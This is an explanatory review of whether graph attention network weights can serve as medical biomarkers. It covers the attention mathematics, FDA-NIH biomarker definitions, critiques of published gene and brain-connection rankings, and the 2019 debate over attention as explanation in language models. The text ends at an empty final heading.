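# Can attention weights in graph neural networks serve as biomarkers?

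## What is an attention weight in a graph network, and what is a biomarker?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and numbers attached to each node, called its features. Medical researchers use these models because much of their data has this form. Genes regulate one another, proteins bind to one another, and the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version called the graph attention network (GAT), which computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge and uses it to set how much information each node takes from each neighbour.

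Attention weights appeal to medical researchers because, if a GAT learns to tell patients from healthy people, the genes or brain regions with the largest weights might be the ones that the disease alters. Some studies select biomarkers this way. For example, *Amogel* (2025), a method for classifying patients from several kinds of molecular data, ranks genes by their average attention and treats the top 100 as biomarkers. Whether this is sound depends on how an attention weight relates to a biomarker, a term that medicine defines fairly strictly.

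### Graphs built from patients

*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (Ali, 2026) built a gene network from the blood of 76 people, 39 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 37 without. Each node is one of the 300 genes whose activity varied most between people. Each node has one feature, the gene's expression, which reflects how much RNA from that gene the blood sample contains. Two genes share an edge if their expression correlates across people (at 0.6 or more, in either direction) or if STRING, a database of protein interactions, links them with a confidence of at least 0.4. The graph had roughly 2,900 to 5,500 edges, depending on which participants Ali used for training, so the average gene had about 19 to 37 neighbours. A node's degree is its number of neighbours, and a node of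 high degree is a hub. Within one training run, all participants have the same edges, and only the 300 expression values differ from person to person.

In brain graphs, the connections usually differ between people too. Functional MRI records a signal over time from each part of the brain, and researchers use an atlas to divide the brain into regions, which become the nodes. Each edge records the correlation between two regions' signals. Chan, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI*, reviewed 65 studies that applied graph networks to such scans and found that 82.1% used brain graphs, with one graph per person or scan. The most common node feature was the region's connection profile, which lists its correlations with all the other regions. With the 116-region version of the most popular atlas, each node therefore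 has 116 numbers, whereas each of Ali's genes has one. *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer’s Stage Assessment* (2026) trained a GAT on brain graphs made from near-infrared light recordings instead of MRI, and compared the attention on each connection across healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease.

A population graph has the same mathematical form as a brain graph, but its nodes are people, and its edges join people who resemble each other in age, sex or some other respect. The model classifies individual nodes, whereas a brain-graph model classifies whole graphs. Only 7.7% of the studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed used population graphs. An attention weight in a population graph belongs to a pair of patients. It may show whose data the model blended into its representation of a given patient, but sorting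 these weights only ranks people, so finding a gene or brain region that could serve as a biomarker requires a further method.

In all these cases researchers choose the edges. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning in Bioinformatics*, insist that building the graph is a modelling decision, not neutral preprocessing. An edge can represent physical binding, regulation of one gene by another, or only a statistical association, and the choice affects how the output can be interpreted. They see graph networks as a way to narrow down what to test in the laboratory, and explicitly not as a replacement for testing.

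### One attention layer, step by step

Graph networks work by message passing. In each layer, every node combines its neighbours' features with its own to produce its new features. The main choice is how much weight to give each neighbour. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the most popular kind according to a survey by Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), the features of neighbour *j* enter the sum for node *i* with a weight of 1/√(*d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>*), where *d* is a node's degree. This weight depends only on the graph, not on the features or on what the model learns. A GAT uses a learned weight instead.

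The layer first multiplies the features *h* of every node by one shared matrix *W*, whose entries the training process adjusts. For node *i* and its neighbour *j* it then computes a raw attention score:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(a^{T}\,[\,W h_i \,\|\, W h_j\,]\right)$$

The double bar joins the two transformed vectors end to end. The vector *a*, which the model also learns, reduces the joined vector to a single number. LeakyReLU leaves that number unchanged if it is positive and multiplies it by 0.2 if it is negative. Veličković and colleagues write that the score indicates the "importance" of node *j*'s features to node *i*. Much of the later confusion comes from the continued use of the word "importance".

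Raw scores can take any value, so the layer puts them on a common scale with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

Here *N<sub>i</sub>* is the neighbourhood of node *i*, in which Veličković and colleagues include the node itself. The result, α<sub>ij</sub>, is the attention weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights within one neighbourhood add up to 1. (Some papers use "attention coefficient" for the raw score and others for the weight, which makes it worth checking which of the two a study has ranked.)

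Suppose gene A has three neighbours, B, C and D, for which the learned vector *a* produces 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5. These numbers are invented, and the example omits A itself from the sum for brevity. LeakyReLU turns −0.5 into −0.1. The exponentials are then 7.39, 2.72 and 0.90, and dividing each by their total, 11.01, gives attention weights of 0.67 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.08 for D. If the researcher had drawn the graph without the edge to D, B's weight would have been 0.73, even though nothing about B had changed.

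The node's new features are the weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed features, passed through a nonlinear function σ:

$$h'_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j\Big)$$

If the transformed features of B, C and D were the single numbers 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, the sum for gene A would be about 0.25. The weights are directional because B has its own neighbourhood and its own softmax, so A's weight in B's sum will generally differ from B's weight in A's sum.

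Most GATs run several of these calculations in parallel. Each calculation, called an attention head, has its own *W* and *a*. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end or, in a final layer, averages them. Veličković and colleagues used multiple heads because they made training more stable.

To diagnose a person, the model must combine many nodes into one prediction. In Ali's network, a first layer with two heads turns each gene's expression value into 64 numbers, and a second layer with one head turns those into 32. The model then averages each of the 32 numbers over all the genes (mean pooling), and a small ordinary neural network converts the averages into a prediction of ADHD or control. Training compares that prediction with the true diagnosis and adjusts *W*, *a* and the other parameters to reduce the error. The diagnosis is the only target, so training does not reward attention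 weights for being biologically correct.

Training fixes the matrix and the vector, but the attention weights are computed separately for each participant because they depend on that participant's features. With three heads over two layers, and a weight in each direction along every edge, a network of this size produces roughly 17,000 to 33,000 attention weights per person. A gene therefore has no single attention weight until someone chooses a rule for reducing these numbers to one, and the arithmetic above limits what any such rule can recover. "Graph Attention Networks", the paper that introduced the method, reports tests of the network's predictions on citation networks and protein data, and states only that studying the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability".

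### What counts as a biomarker

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote a shared glossary because unclear terms were hindering medical product development. The glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), describes a biomarker as a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal biological process, a disease process, or a response to an exposure or treatment. A biomarker may be a molecule, a feature of a tissue sample, something visible on a scan, or a bodily function such as blood pressure. The definition excludes how a patient feels, functions or survives, which is a clinical outcome.

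The glossary sorts biomarkers into seven types by purpose. A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease, as the level of chloride in sweat does for cystic fibrosis. A susceptibility or risk biomarker indicates a person's risk of developing a disease they do not yet have. In patients who are already ill, a prognostic biomarker indicates how likely the disease is to progress or return, and a predictive biomarker identifies those likely to do better or worse than others on a particular treatment. For example, doctors test HIV patients for the gene variant HLA-B\*5701 before prescribing abacavir, because carriers risk a severe skin reaction. Monitoring biomarkers, such as the amount of virus in the blood, are measured repeatedly. Response biomarkers show that a treatment or exposure has had a biological effect, and safety biomarkers show that it is causing harm.

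The same characteristic can be more than one type of biomarker, and each use needs its own evidence. Mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 are prognostic when used to estimate the chance of a second breast cancer, and predictive when used to judge whether an ovarian cancer will respond to a certain class of drugs. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, showing that a marker is predictive generally requires comparing treatment with control in people with and without the marker, usually in a randomised trial. A GAT that has only learned to separate people with a diagnosis from people without one cannot provide that evidence. At best, its ranking points towards a diagnostic biomarker, though papers that publish such rankings often don't state the type.

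A proper description of a biomarker must also specify what another laboratory should measure and how. The Working Group's example is Kidney Injury Molecule 1, a protein that increases when a drug damages the tubules of the kidney. The description gives its identifier in a protein database, its source (urine), the method of measurement (an antibody test called ELISA) and the unit (picograms per millilitre). Nobody can describe an attention weight this way, because it has no specimen or unit. Its value depends on the patient, the parameters learned in a particular training run, and which other nodes the researcher placed in the neighbourhood. A second laboratory could measure the same gene in the same blood sample without the model, but would need the model to reproduce the attention weight.

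When a study calls a high-attention gene a candidate biomarker, the candidate is the gene's expression in blood or tissue, and the attention weight is the reason for choosing it.

The output of an AI system can itself be a biomarker. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* (Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, 2025) reports the consensus of 37 experts on when this holds for cancer. The framework covers software that measures an established marker automatically, software that infers an established marker from cheaper data (such as a mutation from an ordinary stained slide), and software that derives an entirely new score from patients' outcomes. In principle, somebody could freeze a GAT, use it to compute a score for each new patient, and validate that score as a marker of the third kind. The biomarker would then be the score of the whole system. Validating it would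 not show that any single gene in the ranked lists marks the disease.

### Three claims inside one ranking

Calling high-attention genes "candidate biomarkers" implies that the model relied on them, that repeating the analysis would identify them again, and that they are related to the disease. Evidence for one of these claims provides little support for the other two.

Reliance is a matter of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. This may be the worst case, because the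 judge has no reason to doubt the explanation. Similarly, a list of genes that published papers have already linked to a disease looks right whether or not the model used those genes. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement. They also think researchers should test their assumption that attention is inherently interpretable, as they would any other claim.

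They also do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and instead ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, still treats faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and have to rely on proxies based on different assumptions.

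A ranking recurs if it is stable, meaning that it changes little with a new random seed, a new split of the participants, a new sample or a slightly different graph. Researchers usually measure stability with a rank correlation, commonly Spearman's, which compares two orderings of the same items and runs from 1 for identical order through 0 for no relation to −1 for exact reversal. An unstable ranking is a poor basis for naming genes, but even a stable one may be meaningless, because a quirk of the graph or the dataset will also recur each time somebody trains the model on it.

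The third claim is biological or clinical validity, and a model can be faithful but still mislead about it. Doctors diagnose ADHD more often in males, and the public version of Ali's dataset does not record each participant's sex. A network could therefore do better than chance by using genes on the Y chromosome to sort participants by sex. It would really rely on those genes, and the ranking might well recur with every new seed, but the genes would indicate maleness, not ADHD. For this reason, Ali removed a panel of Y-chromosome genes before training. A good biomarker can also rank low, because a model may rely on one of two genes that carry nearly the same information and ignore the other.

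Good predictions also do not show that the genes a network attends to most are biomarkers. Studies usually report predictive performance as the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains this as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUC measures the performance of the whole model, two networks can have the same AUC but rank different genes highest by attention, and the AUC gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

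## How do medical studies turn attention weights into ranked lists?

Researchers must reduce tens of thousands of attention weights per person to one score per gene to get a list of, say, 20 genes from a trained GAT. They choose how to combine weights across heads, layers and patients, whether to compare ill people with healthy ones, how to turn weights on edges into scores for nodes, and how long the list should be. Because of these choices, two teams could publish different candidate genes from the same trained network.

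### The case for using attention

In *Interpretable Context-Aware Multi-Label Retinal Classification with Dual-Hub Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network*, Chanda, Mesinovic and colleagues (2026) treat attention weights as a direct view of how their network combines evidence, because the network has to compute them to make its prediction. The network detects seven conditions from photographs of the retina. It divides each photograph into 256 patches and passes their features to a single hub node, multiplying each patch's features by an attention weight. Chanda and colleagues contrast these weights with Grad-CAM, a method that researchers apply after the prediction to estimate which parts of an image mattered. The network performed about as well as a conventional model that joined the image and clinical data, scoring 76.1% on their main measure against 75.9%.

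Attention also takes little computation when there are many genes. Some studies measure a gene's importance by removing it and recording how much the accuracy falls. The breast cancer data in *Amogel* had 2,502 features after filtering, so this approach would take 2,502 tests. *Amogel* considers pairs because a gene that looks unimportant alone may matter in combination with others, and testing every pair of features would take about 3.1 million tests. A GAT gives a weight to every connected pair in a single pass.

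The weights also differ from patient to patient, which appeals to doctors who want to know why a model made a particular prediction. *Enhancing Molecular Network‐Based Cancer Driver Gene Prediction Using Machine Learning Approaches* (2025), a review of methods for finding the genes that drive cancer, argues that attention weights show more clearly than fixed weights which nodes and edges influence the output.

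Individual weights have these advantages, but a ranked list loses some of them by averaging the weights over heads, layers and patients. The model multiplies features by the weight on one edge, in one head, for one patient. It never uses the average, which is also no longer specific to any one patient.

### Combining heads and layers

Studies often start by averaging each gene's weights across the attention heads. If gene A gets a weight of 0.5 from each of two heads, and gene B gets 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other, both genes average 0.5. Ranking them by their highest weight instead would put B first.

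Layers are harder to combine because, after one layer, a node's features already contain information from its neighbours. A second-layer weight on gene B therefore applies to a mixture of B and the genes around it. Amogel averages the weights from its two layers. Chanda and colleagues map only the first of their three layers, although even there the patches exchange information before the hub collects it. They also rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, so a map with nearly equal weights on all 256 patches would show as much contrast as one dominated by a few.

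*Multimodal graph attention network for COVID-19 outcome prediction* (Keicher, Burwinkel and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the layers' weights instead. The study used records from 132 COVID-19 patients at a Munich hospital, and a larger public dataset, to predict outcomes such as admission to intensive care. Its population graph joins each patient to the seven patients with the most similar clinical measurements and lung scans. The network has two attention layers, so a prediction can draw on patients up to two edges away. To find how much each of these patients contributed, Keicher and colleagues write each layer's weights as a matrix, with one row per patient, and multiply the two matrices.

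Averaging attention weights over layers can produce a different ranking from multiplying the layers' matrices, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in both layers patient P has a weight of 0.8 on patient Q and 0.2 on patient R. In the first layer, Q has a weight of 0.9 on R and 0.1 on itself, while R has a weight of 1 on itself. Averaging P's weights ranks Q first, by 0.8 to 0.2. But most of what P receives from Q in the second layer came from R. Multiplying the matrices reverses the order, giving R a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92 and Q a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The product better describes where the information came from, though it leaves out the learned matrices and the nonlinear step between the layers.

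Keicher and colleagues illustrate the result with one test patient. The network gave more weight to neighbours with the same outcome as the patient than to those with the opposite outcome, and those it weighted most were not always the most similar in their clinical measurements. They take this as a sign that attention finds relevant patients whom a simple similarity measure would miss, but one example is not enough to tell how often that happens. With the same image features, the attention network predicted admission to intensive care with an AUC of 0.725, against 0.690 for a graph network without attention, but both figures varied by about 0.11 between repetitions. The method ranks earlier patients for a doctor to look up, and Keicher and colleagues do not present those patients as biomarkers.

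### Averaging patients and comparing groups

Once the heads and layers are combined, each sample has one weight per edge. Amogel averages these weights over all its samples, which favours edges that receive high attention in both patients and controls. For example, an edge with a weight of 0.6 in both groups ranks above one with 0.4 in patients and 0.1 in controls, although only the second distinguishes the groups. Ranking edges by the difference between the group averages reverses this order. But that difference can also mislead, because an edge can have the same weight in both groups and still help the diagnosis if the features that pass along it differ.

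*Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer’s Stage Assessment* compares attention weights between diagnostic groups. The 83 participants were 19 people with Alzheimer's disease, 37 with mild cognitive impairment and 27 healthy people. A near-infrared device on the forehead recorded each person's blood oxygenation through 48 channels for about five minutes at rest. The channels are the nodes, and an edge joins two channels if the complexity of their signals rises and falls together. The researchers trained a GAT to tell the three groups apart, averaged the attention across its heads, and compared each connection's attention between every pair of groups.

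The comparison between mild impairment and healthy ageing gave the clearest result. All ten top connections had lower attention in people with mild impairment, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.014. Most of the top connections had higher attention in Alzheimer's disease than in mild impairment, but the lowest p-value was 0.054. Between Alzheimer's disease and healthy ageing, every p-value was above 0.11. The researchers suggest that advanced disease affects people in more varied ways. They also acknowledge that the study had few Alzheimer's patients, which could produce the same pattern.

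They report that the maps of attention differences matched the statistical results best when comparing mild impairment with healthy ageing, and poorly for the comparisons with Alzheimer's disease. They treat the match as support for using attention to find biomarkers, but it is weaker support than it seems because the maps and the tests use the same numbers. They define a connection's importance in a GAT as its attention averaged across heads, and their tests compare those values between groups. A connection with a large difference on the map will therefore tend to have a low p-value. A more independent check would compare the groups on the measured coupling between the two channels, without using the model.

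Lower attention also does not necessarily mean that brain areas are less coordinated, although the researchers interpret it that way. The weights in a neighbourhood add up to a fixed total, so the weight on one connection can fall when a person has more connections, even if that connection is just as strong.

The researchers took the most important connections from each of five cross-validation folds and measured how much the lists overlapped with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.104, which means that two lists of 100 connections would share only about 19, even though any two models had three quarters of their training participants in common. The researchers then built a consensus network from connections that appeared in at least three folds. Four connections appeared in four folds, and none appeared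 in all five.

They ran two further checks. They shuffled the diagnoses 5,000 times, repeated the whole procedure each time, and found that the agreement in the consensus network exceeded what chance would produce (p below 0.05). This is good evidence that the recurring connections have something to do with the diagnoses, although it does not rule out other differences between the groups, such as age. The healthy participants were 66 on average and those with Alzheimer's disease 78. (The researchers found no significant correlation between age and the complexity measures they selected.)

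They also deleted the 10% of connections with the highest attention, which lowered the model's macro-F1, a score that averages performance over the three groups, by 0.231. Deleting the same number at random lowered it by 0.026 on average. The model therefore depended on its high-attention connections as a set, but the test does not show whether the consensus connections in particular mattered or whether the order within the top 10% is meaningful.

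### From connections to genes

Attention weights belong to edges, so ranking genes requires combining the weights into a score for each gene. The useful total is the attention a gene receives, because the weights it gives to its neighbours always sum to 1. Summing and averaging the received attention can produce different rankings. Suppose gene B receives 0.67 from gene A and 0.1 from each of nine other genes, while gene E receives 1.0 from its only neighbour. B ranks higher by sum, 1.57 to 1.0, but E ranks higher by average, 1.0 to 0.157. Amogel sums attention over a gene's neighbours to reflect its interactions, which also tends to favour genes with many neighbours. It then checks the top 100 genes in DAVID, a database of gene functions.

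In *GOAT*, Jeong, Koo and colleagues (2023) adjust for neighbourhood size. They studied 300 people with asthma in Korea and trained a network to distinguish eosinophilic asthma, which involves white blood cells called eosinophils, from other asthma. Their method first identifies proteins and metabolites whose levels differ between the subtypes. It then spreads a score outward from the related genes through a network of known interactions, and selects the highest-scoring genes as candidates. A graph transformer classifies each patient from the candidates' expression, DNA methylation and protein levels. It computes raw attention scores with a different formula from a GAT's, but normalises them in the same way.

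To select biomarkers, Jeong and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the degree of the gene that receives the information, and keep every pair of genes for which the result is greater than 1. Both genes in the pair go on the list. The number 1 has a simple meaning here. A gene with *d* neighbours that paid them all equal attention would give each a weight of 1/*d*, and multiplying by *d* gives exactly 1:

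$$d_i\,\alpha_{ij} > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha_{ij} > \frac{1}{d_i}$$

The rule therefore keeps a pair whenever the neighbour receives more than an equal share. In the earlier example, gene A gave weights of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08 to B, C and D. Multiplying these by 3 gives 2.01, 0.75 and 0.24, so only the pair A and B passes. A weight of 0.05 would pass in a neighbourhood of 30 genes, because 30 × 0.05 is 1.5. The scaled weights are easier to compare between small and large neighbourhoods than the raw weights.

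A cut-off of 1 is very lenient, however. The products within a neighbourhood average 1, so at least one product exceeds 1 unless all the weights are equal. Every gene with two or more neighbours and unequal weights would therefore belong to at least one pair that passes, and would go on the list. Averaging the weights over heads or patients first would not change this, because on a fixed graph the averages still add up to 1. If the rule is applied exactly as Jeong and colleagues describe it, and the degree counts the same neighbours as the softmax, it would remove few candidates. Most of the selection would happen in the first stage, before the network computes any attention.

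Jeong and colleagues offer good evidence that their method as a whole finds predictive genes. In tenfold cross-validation, they repeated the selection on each training set, and the selected genes predicted the subtype of unseen patients better than those from four other methods. They also compared ways of choosing the candidate genes. Their first stage gave an AUC of 0.93, against 0.92 for choosing by differences in protein levels and 0.69 for differences in expression. This comparison of candidates does not measure what the attention rule adds.

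Jeong and colleagues are most interested in 23 genes that only GOAT found, including CTNNB1 and JUN, which regulate other genes. Neither gene's expression differed significantly between the subtypes (p = 0.059 and 0.073 after correction for multiple tests). They see this as an advantage of GOAT, because an ordinary comparison of expression would have missed both genes. They cite earlier research linking both genes to eosinophil survival, and their own finding that four of the nine JUN targets with protein measurements differed between the subtypes. This evidence makes a role in the disease plausible. But a laboratory that measured only the expression of CTNNB1 or JUN would have little basis for telling the subtypes apart, so the genes might at best be useful as part of a panel.

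### Lists that only partly reflect attention

*BrainNet Studio* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents software that offers 27 methods for analysing brain networks and can list the most important connections and regions for each method. Zeng and colleagues demonstrate it on MRI scans from 70 people with Alzheimer's disease and 73 without. The demonstrated method divides the brain into eight overlapping subnetworks and computes attention for each. It then combines the attention with the results of ElasticNet, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero to select a smaller set of connections. They averaged the resulting scores over ten cross-validation models and all 143 participants, then listed the top 20 connections and the top 20 regions.

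Attention on a subnetwork cannot distinguish between two regions that belong to the same subnetworks, so any difference in their scores must come from elsewhere, such as ElasticNet. Without separate lists from ElasticNet and from attention, a reader cannot tell how much attention contributed. The top four regions also have very close scores (0.8684, 0.8681, 0.8647 and 0.8640), so a small change in any step could reorder them. A rule that takes the top 20 of 4,005 possible connections will always return 20, even with shuffled diagnoses.

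The model separated the groups well, with an average AUC of 0.953, and Zeng and colleagues relate several of the listed regions to earlier research on Alzheimer's disease. They call the connections and regions candidates that need support from independent data. They also write that the scores are not evidence of established biomarkers and do not show whether a connection is stronger or weaker in patients.

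Elbashir, Alanazi and Mahmood (2025) make a stronger claim in *Decoding Multi-Omics Signatures in Lower-Grade Glioma*, where they classify a group of brain tumours into three subtypes. In the abstract, they write that an analysis using attention "revealed the major subtype-specific biomarkers", name UBA2, LRRC41, ANKRD53 and WDR77, and add that these could serve as diagnostic and therapeutic tools. But the method they describe begins with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Crediting the list to attention is misleading, because the forest's importance scores identify the leading genes and the GAT then helps to select among them according to their place in the protein network.

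Such a list is also of limited use because doctors already define the subtypes by mutations in the IDH genes and the loss of two chromosome arms, 1p and 19q. A gene on one of those arms could separate the subtypes simply because tumours of one subtype have lost a copy of it, so measuring it might add nothing to the existing test.

*Enhancing Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Survival Prediction through Multi-Omics Integration* (Elbashir, Almotilag and colleagues, 2024) does not make clear how the features it ranks could have attention weights. Its population graph connects two patients if their molecular data correlate strongly, so each weight belongs to a pair of patients. Yet the paper reports selecting 7,425 molecular features "that had high attention weights", without giving a rule for transferring a weight from a pair of patients to a feature.

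Only 109 of these features, about 1.5%, could be matched to gene names. Elbashir and colleagues found those genes over-represented in 13 biological pathways, none of them specific to lung cancer, and concluded that the GAT can identify biomarkers "with an attention weight of 1". The softmax in a GAT gives a weight of exactly 1 when a node's neighbourhood has only one member, whatever that member's features are.

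## What did the debate over attention as explanation in language models establish?

Much of the evidence on whether a model relies on the inputs with high attention weights comes from language models. Researchers who built text classifiers used to highlight the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a prediction, much as medical studies now list the genes with the largest weights. Three papers tested this practice in 2019, and later work still uses their methods.

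### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and give each word a vector that also carries information from the surrounding words. A single attention layer then computes a weight for each word, and a final layer makes the prediction from the weighted sum of the vectors. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

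They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the prediction shifts when a word's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out measures how much it shifts when the word is removed. Agreement was modest. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients for film reviews, and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on hockey and baseball. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

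The recurrent network seemed to be part of the problem. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that a recurrent network mixes the words so thoroughly that the weight on one word's vector is no longer closely tied to that word.

They then changed only the trained network's attention weights. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, they got close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted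 "was", but the network gave the review a score of 0.01 with both.

### The clinical notes

Two of the datasets were discharge summaries from intensive care. In one, the network had to classify whether a summary carried the diagnostic code for diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. The summaries averaged about 1,900 words in the diabetes dataset and 2,200 in the anaemia dataset.

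For diabetes, attention correlated with gradients at 0.38 in the summaries with the code and 0.47 in those without. Its correlations with leave-one-out were 0.38 and 0.44. For anaemia, all the correlations lay between 0.42 and 0.44. They were statistically significant in every summary, but Jain and Wallace attributed this to the length of the documents, which makes even a weak correlation detectable. With the simple encoder, the correlations with gradients were 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia.

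Changing the weights gave results more favourable to attention in summaries with the diabetes code. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and very different weights that preserved it were hard to find. In summaries without the code, such weights were easy to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops sharply unless they get enough weight, while no particular word signals its absence. A correlation over 1,900 words would barely reflect this, because most of the words are irrelevant and their ranking is largely noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention might agree with other measures on the top few items even where the overall correlation is low.

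That possibility matters for biomarker studies, which publish only the top of the list. But the diabetes result is a favourable case, in which a doctor has already written down a few strong indicators. A disease that slightly alters the expression of many genes may have no comparable indicators.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, not whether those vectors still correspond to particular words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. The networks sorted questions by topic or reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers.

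In one type of recurrent network that applies attention to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, even though these networks typically assign weights to ten sentences or fewer. In about 8% to 12% of documents, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not.

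Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the model's decision changed, and repeated this with a ranking based on gradients. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually beat a random order, but in all 16 models whose encoders mixed neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Attention roughly matched or beat gradients only in models without such encoders. This agrees with what Jain and Wallace found using a different method, and is probably the early debate's most useful result for anyone working with graphs.

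Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. But their test can understate an item's importance. If a document contains several sentences that are each enough for the same decision, removing one of them does not change the decision, even though the network used it.

### The reply: what would count as a real alternative?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them, and nobody had shown that a trained network would produce those weights. The search was also loosely constrained. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one number, the predicted probability, to preserve.

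"Attention is not not Explanation" also distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations. If an explanation only has to be plausible, finding a second one does not make the first false, and the right test is to ask people to judge it. If it has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, the paper agrees that finding several very different sets of weights for the same prediction is a problem. A biomarker ranking has to meet this stricter definition.

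Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest, a uniform-attention baseline, trains the same network with every attention weight fixed at the same value and checks whether it performs worse. On two news datasets, fixing the weights barely lowered the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms), from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets, because attention can hardly explain a prediction that does not depend on it. Learned attention mattered more on the clinical notes, where it raised F1 from 0.706 to 0.775 for diabetes and from 0.899 to 0.938 for anaemia.

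In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed to measure how much the attention weights varied. The weights were surprisingly consistent on short film-review sentences but differed a good deal on summaries without the diabetes code. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries are therefore less remarkable than they look. The variation between seeds is still a problem for anyone who wants to rank features by attention.

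The most demanding test was to train a rival network, the adversary, on the whole dataset. Its training loss for each text was

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where *a* is the adversary and *b* the original network. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. On diabetes, the best adversary had the same F1 as the original network, 0.775, and its predictions differed by only 0.015 on average, with a divergence of 0.41 between the weights. On anaemia it reached 0.48 with no loss of F1. So trainable alternatives do exist, although they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

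Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation and forced it to use a given set of weights. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
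| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original network's weights were better than those the simpler model learned for itself, which is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were usually much worse. The diabetes figure is less convincing because Wiegreffe and Pinter used a higher λ here than for their best diabetes adversary, and at that setting the adversary's own F1 had fallen to 0.690, so its weights may have been poor because the network itself predicted poorly. The argument holds on full film reviews, where the adversary itself still scored 0.905 but its weights only got the simpler model to 0.700. It fails on anaemia, where the adversary predicted as well as the original and its weights were just as useful to the simpler model, despite being far from the original weights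 (a divergence of about 0.58). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the dataset's many chronic cases and partly to the adversary's weights having diverged less than on the other datasets.

*Order in the Court* (2021) later also challenged the correlation test, which both sides had accepted. It compared a range of attribution methods and found little correlation among them, so low agreement between attention and gradients doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients as ground truth.

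### What the weights leave out

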